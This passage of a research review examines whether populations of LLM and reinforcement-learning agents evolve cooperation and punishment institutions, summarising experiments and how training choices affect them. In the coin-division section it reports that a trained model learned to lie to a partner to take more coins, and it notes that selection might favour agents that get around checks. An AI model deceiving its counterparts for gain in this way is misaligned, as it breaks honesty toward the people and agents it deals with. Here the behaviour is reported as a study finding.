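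It is less clear that selection caused the rise. If survivors go on giving as before, average giving changes from one generation to the next by

$$(S-P)+\tfrac{1}{2}(N-S),$$

where *P* is the old generation's average, *S* the survivors' and *N* the newcomers'. The first term reflects who survived, through selection or luck, and the second reflects how newcomers rewrote the strategies. Suppose a generation gives 50% on average, its survivors 48% and the newcomers 56%. Giving then rises to 52% even though the stingier agents survived.

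Something like this may have happened with Claude. Its best run had only six generations in which the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, not many more than chance would produce. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that rewriting may have favoured generosity, and propose testing new strategies against a fixed set of partners.

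In a second version, donors could also punish their partner by giving up some units to take away twice as many of the partner's. Average wealth rose somewhat with Claude, barely changed with GPT-4o and fell sharply with Gemini. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. A ten-generation run has 1,440 encounters, so this is about 206 punishments per run for Gemini, 24 for GPT-4o and one for Claude.

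Claude's improvement therefore can't have come from the fines. The prompt warned agents that others might punish them, and that warning alone may have deterred free-riding. The improvement may also be luck, since results varied widely between the five runs. Either way, selection had almost no punishment to act on, so a Claude population could have lost its willingness to punish without behaving differently. Gemini had the opposite problem of too much punishment, which was wasteful because every unit spent on punishing destroyed three units in total. A punishment rate averaged over ten generations doesn't show whether selection was reducing this waste.

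### Rebuilding the classic models

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, rebuilt Boyd and Richerson's model of moralistic punishment with eight agents running on Llama 3. The agents dined in two groups of four and split the bill, so each was tempted to order the expensive meal. Each agent's prompt assigned it a strategy. Reluctant cooperators ordered the expensive meal until somebody punished them. Easy-going cooperators always ordered the cheap meal and never punished anyone. Punishers also always ordered the cheap meal, but they punished agents that ordered the expensive one. Moralists did the same as punishers and also punished agents that failed to punish.

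After each meal, agents compared payoffs and copied one another's strategies using the imitation rule given earlier, with *s* = 1. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran one ten-meal simulation for each combination of two starting mixtures and three settings for the fine.

| Starting mixture | Fine left to the model's judgement | Fine 3 times the punisher's loss | Fine 6 times the punisher's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
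| 3 moralists, 2 punishers, 2 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists and punishers coexist | Moralists take over |
| 2 moralists, 2 punishers, 3 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists take over | Moralists and punishers alternate |

Punishment prevailed whenever the prompt specified a large enough fine. Doubling the fine helped moralists in one mixture but not in the other. This difference is probably due to drift, because moralists and punishers earn the same once everyone orders the cheap meal, and chance can quickly eliminate either type in a population of eight.

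The language model mattered little here, because the agents carried out their assigned strategies almost without error. The simulation mainly tests Boyd and Richerson's payoffs in a very small population. At least half of the agents punished from the start, so the result doesn't show that punishers can spread when they start out rare. The simulation also had no exploration, so nothing could challenge the punishers after the reluctant and easy-going cooperators died out.

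*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) uses a version of Axelrod's norms game that gives agents more freedom. Seven GPT-4 agents each choose whether to take a test honestly for about 50 points or cheat for about 30 more, and everyone learns who cheated. They then discuss the results, and any agent can give up 20 points to deduct 90 from another. Each agent's prompt includes scores out of 7 for boldness and vengefulness, which its copies inherit. After each round of test and discussion, the two agents with the most points leave two copies each, the middle three leave one each and the bottom two leave none. One agent's boldness or vengefulness score then changes at random.

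This rule disadvantages punishers, who survive only if at least two other agents score lower. If one agent cheats and another punishes it, the cheater ends with about −10 points and the punisher with 30, while the other five have about 50 each. The cheater and the punisher are the bottom two, so selection removes both.

Over 40 generations, punishment increased and then settled, and both traits stayed near the middle of the scale. Horiguchi and colleagues conclude that a balance of the two traits helped agents survive. But random changes alone would also keep the averages near the middle, so this experiment also needs a neutral control without selection.

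Horiguchi and colleagues also let agents inherit personality descriptions of about ten words, which the model rephrased in each generation. They ran this version five times, again for 40 generations each. Cheats quickly disappeared in two runs, but in another a large share of agents kept cheating. Punishment was generally more common where cheating was more common, so frequent punishment didn't mean that agents were honest.

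Horiguchi and colleagues also ran separate discussions without selection, in which all seven agents had high scores for both traits. When an honest agent punished a cheat, another cheat sometimes retaliated. In two discussions where nearly every agent had cheated, agents that punished cheating were punished for disrupting the group. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a kind of metanorm, but it is closer to the counter-punishment in Nikiforakis's experiment, because the groups punished agents for enforcing a rule rather than for failing to enforce one. These discussions show that GPT-4 agents could defend cheating in this way, but not that selection would favour it.

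### A shared fishery with punishment and votes

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong et al., 2025) combines punishment with voting on rules. Agents fish from a shared stock that regrows, and nobody tells them how their catch affects it. Each round they choose how hard to fish and may give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent. They also read how some of the others are doing, propose a rule in plain language and vote on the proposals. A simulation ends when the stock collapses, an agent starves or 50 rounds have passed.

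Gupta and colleagues describe payoff-biased imitation as the main evolutionary force in their framework. In their simulations with simple programmed agents, low earners copy the strategies of high earners. The language-model agents instead read about their peers' results and decide for themselves what to change. They don't copy strategies directly, and no agent reproduces or replaces another. The language-model part of the study is therefore about learning from successful peers, and any selection in it is indirect.

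To test what helped groups survive, Gupta and colleagues removed the information about peers, the vote or both. Groups with neither survived for 16.2 rounds on average, those with only peer information for 17.6, and those with only the vote for 27.1. The average across all four set-ups was 21.0 rounds. If that figure weights the set-ups equally, as the sample sizes suggest, groups with both lasted about 23 rounds.

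Learning from successful peers added little without voting and seems to have done harm when combined with it. A likely reason is that agents that overfish do best for a while, so agents that copy the current leader deplete the stock sooner. In populations that started out selfish, groups with voting alone lasted 38.2 rounds. But voting didn't help every model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted only 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3.

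Agents could punish in all four set-ups, so this comparison can't show whether punishment mattered. Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of punishment only with the programmed agents, whose cooperation collapsed sooner when punishment was switched off after 15 rounds.

### Selection without sanctions

Other studies left out sanctions, which gives an idea of what sanctions would have to overcome. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant playing on their behalf. Three language models, instructed to be either collective or selfish, wrote the strategies as computer programs. Each user inherited a model and an instruction, then received a random program written by that model under that instruction. Users copied one another by the imitation rule, with *s* = 1 and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1,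 and occasionally switched at random. Each simulation lasted 2,000 generations.

The table shows welfare on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best), followed by the share of users with the collective instruction.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 65% (40% collective) | 4% (11% collective) |
| Averting a shared disaster | 57% (18% collective) | 23% (9% collective) |
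| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% (56% collective) | 15% (19% collective) |

Larger groups did worse partly because their members gained more by not contributing. The public goods game doubled contributions whatever the group size, so each unit contributed returned 0.5 units to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more in composition. If half of all users are collective, a random group of 64 is almost never made up entirely of collective users, but one in 16 groups of four is, and its members then do well and attract imitators.

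The programs could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones. A program could respond to free-riders only by withdrawing its own cooperation.

Cooperation did much better in two-player games. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) told four newer models to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of 12 agents inherited one of these attitudes and drew a matching program for each game of 1,000 rounds. The population evolved under a Moran process without mutation, so one attitude eventually took over. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this process 500 times for each combination of model, prompt style and starting conditions. Cooperative agents took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style when the three attitudes were equally common at the start and no agent made mistakes.

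This design allows a test for drift, because without selection each attitude would take over with probability equal to its starting share. The next table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, averaged across the 12 combinations.

| Starting population | No mistakes | 10% of moves go wrong | Expected from drift alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 13% | 29% | 33% |
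| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 42% | 65% | 67% |

Without mistakes, selection worked strongly against aggression, even when aggressive agents started as the majority. The outcome was close to random drift with mistakes, and the aggressive attitude won most of the runs in which it started as the majority, mainly because of that initial majority.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes the conflict with Willis and colleagues' results and leaves open whether population size or the selection method explains it. The games also differ. In a two-player game, withdrawing cooperation is a sanction that harms only the free-rider. Mistakes weaken this sanction because agents retaliate against partners who meant to cooperate.

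In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played pairwise games on networks and inherited written prompts over 100 generations. Cooperation also persisted in this setup, but its stability depended heavily on the shape of the network.

A larger population can help cooperation if the groups within it stay small. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five models play a game in which six agents must jointly contribute 120 units or risk losing their savings. They used the payoffs to calculate which model imitation would favour in the long run. If the whole population is one group of six, selection favours the model that contributes least. When missing the target carries a 90% risk of loss, groups of the selected models would reach it 47% of the time, compared with 76% if each group's model were chosen at random.

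In a population of 30 that forms random groups of six, selection instead favours a model that contributes exactly its fair share if the risk is moderate or high. The change appears in populations as small as seven or eight agents. Members of a failing group then compete with members of successful groups as well as with one another. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts collapsed into defection under selection between individuals but stayed prosocial under selection between groups.

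### Has any population evolved an institution?

None of these studies showed a sanctioning institution that arose, produced a net gain in payoff and resisted invasion. The next table compares the four studies that made sanctions available.

| | Where punishment came from | Who paid for it | What could challenge it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | An option in the prompt | The punisher | Six new strategies each generation |
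| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Strategies assigned to at least half of the agents | The punisher | Nothing once other strategies had died out |
| Horiguchi and colleagues | An option in the prompt, with inherited vengefulness | The punisher | One random change each generation, or rephrased personalities |
| Gupta and colleagues | An option in the prompt | The punisher | New proposals each round, but no new agents |

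All four gave agents a built-in way to punish and left individual punishers to bear the burden. Agents could not set up a fund for punishment, and no group decided who should punish or how to share that burden. The fishery came closest to having shared rules, but its designers provided the voting procedure, and each member still chose whether to enforce the rules the group had voted for.

The successful Claude populations in the giving game may have come closest to a self-sustaining norm. Agents learned to give less to stingy partners without being told to, enforcing this didn't make them poorer, and the norm was tested in every generation as agents with new strategies joined. But these newcomers had just read the survivors' advice and tended to be generous, so the test was mild. A harder test would add committed free-riders, or agents that give to everyone regardless of reputation, to a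 population that already cooperates.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* sets two tests besides removing the sanctions. Behaviour must become more uniform within a population, and repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to settle on different rules. The second test distinguishes a norm from behaviour that the game forces on every group. Outcomes did differ between runs in the giving game and in the version of Axelrod's game with written personalities. But none of the four studies let language-model agents establish a regime and then removed their means of enforcing it, so it remains unclear whether sanctions sustained the behaviour seen in any of these populations.

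A convincing experiment would start with free-riders and only a few punishers, and let agents inherit rules about who gives up payoff to enforce sanctions as well as who gets punished. It would later introduce free-riders and second-order free-riders, and then remove the sanctions. It would also need a neutral version with the same rewriting and the same turnover of agents, but where payoffs did not affect which agents were copied.

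## Which features of a training regime decide the outcome?

Training many AI agents together involves choosing whose reward each agent learns from, whom it meets, what it can see and how long an episode lasts. The conditions found so far correspond to seven such choices. In the table, "tested" means researchers varied the feature among AI agents and measured cooperation or sanctions. "Carried over" means the evidence comes from evolutionary models or studies of people.

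| Choice | Setting that seems to help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets credit for reward | Credit for the group's result, plus practice against outsiders | Tested for cooperation, not for institutions |
| Leaving and choosing partners | A safe alternative to the task, and groups of similar agents | Grouping tested, exit carried over |
| Failing to enforce | Visible and sanctioned | Carried over |
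| Punishing contributors | Blocked, or checked before it takes effect | Checks tested without selection, the rest carried over |
| Exploration | Enough that offences keep occurring | Effect on cooperation tested, effect on sanctions carried over |
| Episode length and communication | Long episodes in which agents can agree on a standard | Mostly carried over, with mixed tests |
| Who controls enforcement | The designer | Tested |

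### Who gets the credit

In the five-agent game, an agent gets back 0.6 of each unit it contributes, so an agent that learns from its own payoff earns 0.4 more for each unit it withholds. If it learns from the group's total payoff instead, each unit it contributes adds 2 to its reward, and the dilemma disappears.

Copies of one model can also face a weaker dilemma. Suppose *k* of the five agents run on the same weights and always act alike. If they all contribute, each copy earns 0.6*k* − 1 more than if they all withhold. A single copy therefore loses 0.4 by contributing, but two copies gain 0.2 each and five gain 2 each. A developer that compared two versions of a model by how well each version's copies did together would keep the version that contributes.

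Ordinary reinforcement learning misses this gain because it credits each copy's action with only that copy's own payoff. Withholding earns a copy 0.4 more whatever the others do, so every update pushes the shared network towards withholding, even though all five copies end up with 0 each instead of 2. Sharing weights weakens the dilemma only if the copies also share reward, or if selection compares whole models.

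Cooperation learned from shared reward may fail when agents are placed with unfamiliar partners. A model trained only with copies of itself that all contribute never encounters a free-rider, so training doesn't reward it for learning to recognise or sanction one. If it then contributes in a group with four free-riders, it earns −0.4 and they earn 0.6 each.

### Evolving a motive

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, selected some parts of an agent on individual performance and others on group performance. Groups of five agents collected apples in one of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean polluted water, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples regrow more slowly when fewer remain nearby. Agents could also tag one another, which took 1 point from the tagger and 50 from its target.

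The agents changed on two timescales. On the fast timescale, each agent's policy network learned from the apples it collected plus an inner reward, which a small second network computed from what each of the five players had recently earned. On the slow timescale, evolution copied and mutated networks in a population of 50. Fitness depended only on apples and losses from tagging, so an inner reward could spread only through its effect on behaviour.

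In one arrangement, each agent had its own reward network, which survived if that agent did well. In the other, all five players in an episode shared one reward network, which survived if the group did well. Evolution still selected policy networks on individual results. Wang and colleagues also compared random groups with groups of agents that had recently been about equally cooperative, which they measured in Cleanup by time spent cleaning.

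| Inner reward | Groups | Total reward of the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| None | Similar agents | No better |
| Individual | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Individual | Similar agents | Very high |
| Shared | Random | As high as with similar agents |

An agent with a motive to clean ends up with fewer apples than its companions, so selection on individuals works against that motive. A motive shared by the whole group avoids this problem. Grouping similar agents was not enough by itself, because agents without an inner reward still learned only from the apples they collected themselves.

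Punishment played little part in this success. In Harvest, agents could tag one another, which destroyed 51 points each time, and they did so less with the best shared motive than with individual motives. The network that evolved for Cleanup mostly made agents value others' rewards. Selection on group results therefore produced concern for others but not a sanctioning institution. The experiment also relied on agents seeing everyone's rewards accurately, and no episode mixed agents with and without the shared motive.

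Later researchers have found other sources for such motives. Köster, Vinitsky and their colleagues built in a reward for punishing, and Caftory and colleagues trained a shared reward network on rankings of whole episodes rather than evolving the network.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents with no social motive learned to cooperate in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, learning only from their own payoffs. Half of an agent's episodes were against another learner, and half were against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. Nobody told the agent which kind of opponent it faced. Agents learned to defect instead if they trained only against other learners, or if a label identified the opponent.

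Weis and colleagues traced this result to the need to adapt. An agent that meets varied opponents learns to work out what each one is doing and respond during the episode. A partner can exploit this by conceding just enough to keep the agent cooperating. When both agents try this, each pushes the other towards more cooperation. The experiment paired small networks, and in a pair an agent can sanction its partner by defecting, so it doesn't show who would bear the burden of enforcement in a larger group.

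### Training language models in social dilemmas

Language models start out more cooperative than untrained networks, but this may not last. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by reinforcement learning in three two-player games. Each model played against itself and learned from its own payoff. All of them learned to play greedily in every game, as expected from the argument about weight sharing.

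In one of the games, two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, one agent values a coin at 10 points and the other values it at 1, and neither knows at first which role it has. They exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. They do best if whoever values the coins more takes them all, which earns each agent an average of 50 points a round. Agents trained on their own payoffs learned to describe their private information honestly but still ask for every coin. These proposals split the coins evenly, so each agent averages only 27.5 points a round.

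Training on the sum of both agents' payoffs produced near-perfect cooperation, but only with partners trained the same way. The table shows the average payoff of the agent in each row against each kind of partner.

| | Against own-payoff agents | Against summed-payoff agents | Against Advantage Alignment agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own payoff | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Trained on summed payoffs | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
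| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Advantage Alignment is a training method that makes an agent's treatment of its partner depend on how the agent itself has fared. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. The method reinforces agent 1's action at time *t* in proportion to

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k,$$

where *A*<sup>1</sup> and *A*<sup>2</sup> are the two agents' advantages, γ discounts time and β sets how much the partner's advantage counts. Suppose an action has an advantage of 0.5 for the agent and 1 for its partner, and βγ is 0.5. If the agent's recent advantages sum to 2, the total is 1.5 and training encourages the action. If they sum to −2, the total is −0.5 and training discourages it. Agents trained this way learned to take coins from a greedy partner and to resume cooperating once the partner did.

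These payoffs also suggest how selection would act. A greedy newcomer could spread in a population trained on summed payoffs, where it earns 50.6 against the residents' 49.9, but not among Advantage Alignment agents, where it earns 30.0 against their 41.6. A rare Advantage Alignment agent among greedy ones earns 26.2 against their 27.5, and would start to do better only once its kind made up about 10% of the population. Like peer punishers, these agents do well when they are common but have trouble spreading when they are rare. Piche and colleagues didn't run this selection process, and the averages are uncertain because training sometimes failed, with two of eight Advantage Alignment runs still ending in greedy play.

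Piche and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort. Rock-paper-scissors decided which player valued the coins more. The small model learned to take more than its share, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. When trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate.

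Agents can fail with unfamiliar partners even when nobody gains by cheating. In *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026), a humanoid robot that had learned to take a parcel from one partner succeeded 90% to 95% of the time with that partner but only 31% with unfamiliar ones. Further training with a hidden delay before the handover raised its success rate with unfamiliar partners to 80%. Good results among copies are therefore weak evidence about how agents will treat other partners.

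### Partners, enforcement and exploration

A designer can let agents leave by offering a solo task with a lower reward than successful teamwork but a higher one than a failed team. In the evolutionary models, this option lets punishers spread when they are rare, but nobody has tested whether it does so for trained agents. Grouping similarly cooperative agents worked for Wang and colleagues because they measured cooperativeness themselves. Agents that reported their own cooperativeness would have a reason to exaggerate it.

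Keeping the same partners also matters. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models cooperated when they played one partner repeatedly, but far less when their partners varied. Reputation can partly replace a lasting partner. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) found that agents which learned to use reputations cooperated more than the alternatives in populations of 10, 30 and 60. With the same amount of training, they cooperated less in the larger populations.

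Sanctions on those who fail to enforce have the strongest support from models and human experiments, but almost none from experiments with trained agents. To apply these sanctions, agents need records that go back more than one step, as in the giving game, so that they can tell punishment from free-riding. Tewolde and colleagues point out that such records also help expose agents that cooperate with everyone and so leave enforcement to others.

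If agents can fine contributors, the designer can restrict whom they may fine or check each accusation before a fine is imposed. Ye and Steinhardt showed that checks help language-model agents, but selection might still favour agents that learn to get around the checks. Wang and colleagues let any agent tag any other, which is realistic, but their tagging figures therefore include both enforcement and aggression.

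Exploration affects trained agents differently from the populations in the models. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had 900 agents on a grid play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. The agents shared one network and learned from their own payoffs. The more randomly they chose actions in early training, the less they cooperated in the final test, after learning had stopped. Weng and Lee found that the network had come to represent cooperative and uncooperative situations in nearly the same way. Dividing the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, reduced the loss of cooperation.

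None of these agents could punish, so the experiment doesn't show how exploration affects sanctions. In the models, exploration helps by supplying free-riders so that punishers keep punishing, provided that it doesn't also supply many antisocial punishers. A designer could get the same benefit with less noise by keeping some scripted free-riders in the training pool. Piche and colleagues used a related method, making agents play against earlier versions of themselves. Without it, Advantage Alignment agents returned to greedy play in a game about dividing several kinds of items.

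### Longer episodes and more information

Long episodes gave punishment time to become worthwhile in human experiments, but language models can cooperate less when given a longer history. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model families before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and satisfy preferences. Copies of each model played social dilemmas for 200 rounds.

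Showing the models the last 40 rounds instead of the last 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point before post-training, about 8 points after training on demonstrations, and about 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards. In a public goods game with a return of 0.6 per unit, as in the five-agent game, models that could see 40 rounds contributed 59% of the time before post-training and 39% of the time after either stage of post-training.

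Teo's finding that instruction training raised opening contributions doesn't necessarily contradict this, because an opening move shows how a model treats a stranger, not how it responds to a record of failures in later rounds. Liu and colleagues' agents also had no separate way to punish, so they could only sanction others by withdrawing cooperation. Longer episodes might just give agents more time to stop cooperating unless they also have a more precise sanction.

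Communication helped people make punishment worthwhile, and it helped the language-model agents studied by Muralidharan and colleagues respond to ratings. But the coin game shows that communication isn't enough when training rewards each agent only for its own payoff. Agents in that game learned to tell the truth and still take everything, or to lie when their partner was gullible.

### Leaving enforcement with the designer

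Tewolde and colleagues tested mechanisms that the agents couldn't remove. Six language models played four social dilemmas, and all of them defected in a single round with no added mechanism. One mechanism let agents hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public. Another let them agree on contracts that moved payoffs between them according to what each did. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation among capable models.

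A contract can deter withholding as a fine does, but without destroying any payoff. If an agent in the five-agent game has to pay the others a total of 0.5 whenever it withholds, it gains 0.4 by withholding but loses 0.5, so it does better to contribute. If it withholds anyway, the group still earns 8, because the payment stays within the group. The software enforces the contract, so no member has to give up payoff to do so.

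Tewolde and colleagues then used the replicator equation to calculate how the mix of models would change if models with higher payoffs became more common. Under these arrangements, selection increased cooperation. This is direct evidence that payoff-driven selection can produce the cooperation a designer wants once cooperating brings higher payoffs, but it doesn't show whether the agents would have created or funded the arrangements.

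### Selection after release

Selection continues after training ends. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* compares training to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce. The imitation strength in the models corresponds to how quickly users switch to better-performing agents and developers replace weak ones.

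Suppose a shopping agent refuses to buy from the cheapest seller because that seller has cheated other customers. Its user pays more, but everyone benefits if the seller reforms. Users who compare agents by price would switch to an agent that buys from the cheapest seller and leaves enforcement to others. A developer whose model acts for many of the customers has more reason to keep the sanction, because its copies receive more of the benefit. But if users compare individual agents, a rival that doesn't enforce can still take that developer's customers.

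Even millions of agents may amount to a small population under selection if most of them run on a few models, because one update could remove a willingness to punish from much of the market at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also warns that selecting systems by how they perform relative to rivals could favour spite and vengefulness. It accepts that cooperation often depends on punishing defectors, but considers vengefulness a crude way to achieve this. These are inferences from theory, and real users did not do the selecting in any of the experiments with AI agents.

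Outside institutions can change what the market rewards. The Cooperative AI Foundation's September 2026 *New Memo* recommends standard identities for agents, model registries, incident reporting, and the use of liability, insurance and purchasing standards to encourage cooperation. Lasting identities would make reputations possible. A buyer that required agents to respect others' sanctions would give developers a reason to keep that behaviour.

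### Growing or designing institutions

The case for growing institutions starts from the limits of written rules, which Muralidharan and colleagues describe as precise but more rigid than norms, which cover more situations and adapt. *In Search of Machine Normativity* adds that researchers who build human norms into language models learn about those norms rather than the ones that groups of models would produce. Growing an institution could reveal arrangements that nobody thought to design, but selection doesn't ensure that they serve people, or even the agents.

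Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue for designed institutions that do not depend on how each agent is built. A designer can decide what counts as an offence, check the evidence and sometimes make an offence impossible, so no one has to punish it. This works best on a platform that controls the agents' actions or payoffs, and is harder to arrange between companies because no single operator controls everyone.

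In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell combine designed rules with enforcement by many agents. They start from a theory by Hadfield and Barry Weingast, in which a "classification institution", such as a court or a village meeting, decides which behaviour deserves punishment, and ordinary members do the punishing. Members have to punish the same things, so the institution's judgements must be clear, stable, general and neutral.

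The essay proposes new public bodies for AI agents, made up of citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries. These bodies would write standards, produce training examples and answer agents' questions about unclear cases while they work. Agents would help enforce the standards, for example by refusing to trade with a company that ignores court orders. The essay argues that no designer can anticipate every case, and that even a state's laws depend on police, judges and citizens choosing to uphold them.

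This would address antisocial punishment and harmful conventions better than selection alone, because a public body would decide what to punish and could revise its decisions. But it doesn't settle who would give up payoff to punish. Hadfield and her co-authors call the motive for punishing on others' behalf an open question in the behavioural sciences. They suggest it may be a built-in taste, a duty that others enforce, or a way to signal support for the shared order. A developer could train a taste for enforcement into its agents, but users could switch to agents without it. A duty to punish would survive that competition better if other agents, or the platforms they trade on, turned away agents that ignored it.
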